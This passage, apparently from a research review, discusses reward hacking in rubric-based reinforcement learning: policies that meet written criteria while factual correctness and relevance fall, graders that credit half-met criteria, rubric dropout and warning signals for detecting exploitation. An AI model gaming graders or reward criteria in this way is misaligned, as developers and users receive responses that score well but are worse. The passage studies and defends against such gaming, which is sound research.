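The source of the labels is probably the most important difference. Wolf and colleagues' gold model compared whole responses, so its labels could correct any mistake, including ones nobody had described, whereas the counselling pairs could correct only the listed faults. Because the preferred replies also had to score well under the old reward model, the new model may have learned the old one's other mistakes.

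One targeted retraining failed, which shows that the policy can find other exploits after the known ones are removed. Several rounds of retraining with fresh labels from psychologists might still work.

### How policies game written criteria

Criteria reward only what someone has written down, and it is easier to list the good qualities of a response than all the ways it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 per cent concerned correctness or things to avoid.

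Researchers trained a policy on medical questions, using a strong model to grade its responses against set criteria, then asced three leading models to compare its responses with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were shown the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The grader had mostly applied the criteria correctly, and the policy had become worse by meeting them.

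A weaker grader adds mistakes of its own. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited to a policy by its grader that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. A typical mistake was to give full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion.

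They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them in the prompt. In every run, the difference closely followed the leading models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. It can't reveal a quality that the criteria omit, because it measures only how far the policy has absorbed the criteria.

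Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a list harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each step they ignore a random share of the criteria, the same ones for every response in the group. If the reward ignores each criterion with probability $f$, a response's lead over its group, $u$, becomes random, with

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

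where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the lead on the full list and $\delta_k$ is the response's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose two responses each lead by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten equal ones. With $f$ at 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

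In their science runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full list of criteria, and 16.4 points when they dropped about half of them. Dropout worked better when they dropped criteria with similar meanings together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight, but if they are dropped as a block, they disappear half the time.

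Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the gold score. On medical questions, the average gold score late in training was 27.0 with that weighting, 28.2 with no change and 30.1 with half the criteria dropped. Rubric Curriculum RL also concentrates weight, putting half of it on one criterion, but it switches to a new criterion every 100 steps, which may be why it avoided the same result.

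### Faults that appear before their penalties

Dynalize can't penalise a fault until the policy has produced it often enough for the proposer to find. The requirement for examples from two groups prevents hasty penalties but delays necessary ones. If a fault occurs independently in each response, its chance of appearing in at least two of the 16 sampled groups is:

| Share of responses with the fault | Chance per round |
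|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% |

The proposer must then recognise the pattern as a fault. Openings such as "Okay" are easy to spot, but a habit of tidy endings might look like good writing.

A penalty added late in training, once a fault has spread, also has less effect, because a fault that every response in a group shares cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. With 16 responses per group, if 60 per cent of responses have the fault, almost every group contains both faulty and fault-free responses, so the penalty can work. At 99 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups would contain only faulty responses, and the penalty would have no effect in them.

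*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defects in the criteria before policy training starts, as a complement to methods that work during training. Repairs made in advance depend on anticipating the exploit, which is difficult, and this led Rezaei and colleagues to look for criteria during the run.

Planting known biases in a judge is one way to measure the delay. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases so that they could identify when a policy began to exploit them. They also tested an agent that looks for that moment in the training logs. Developers could run a penalty proposer in the same environment and measure how many steps it takes to find each bias and how far the exploit has spread by then.
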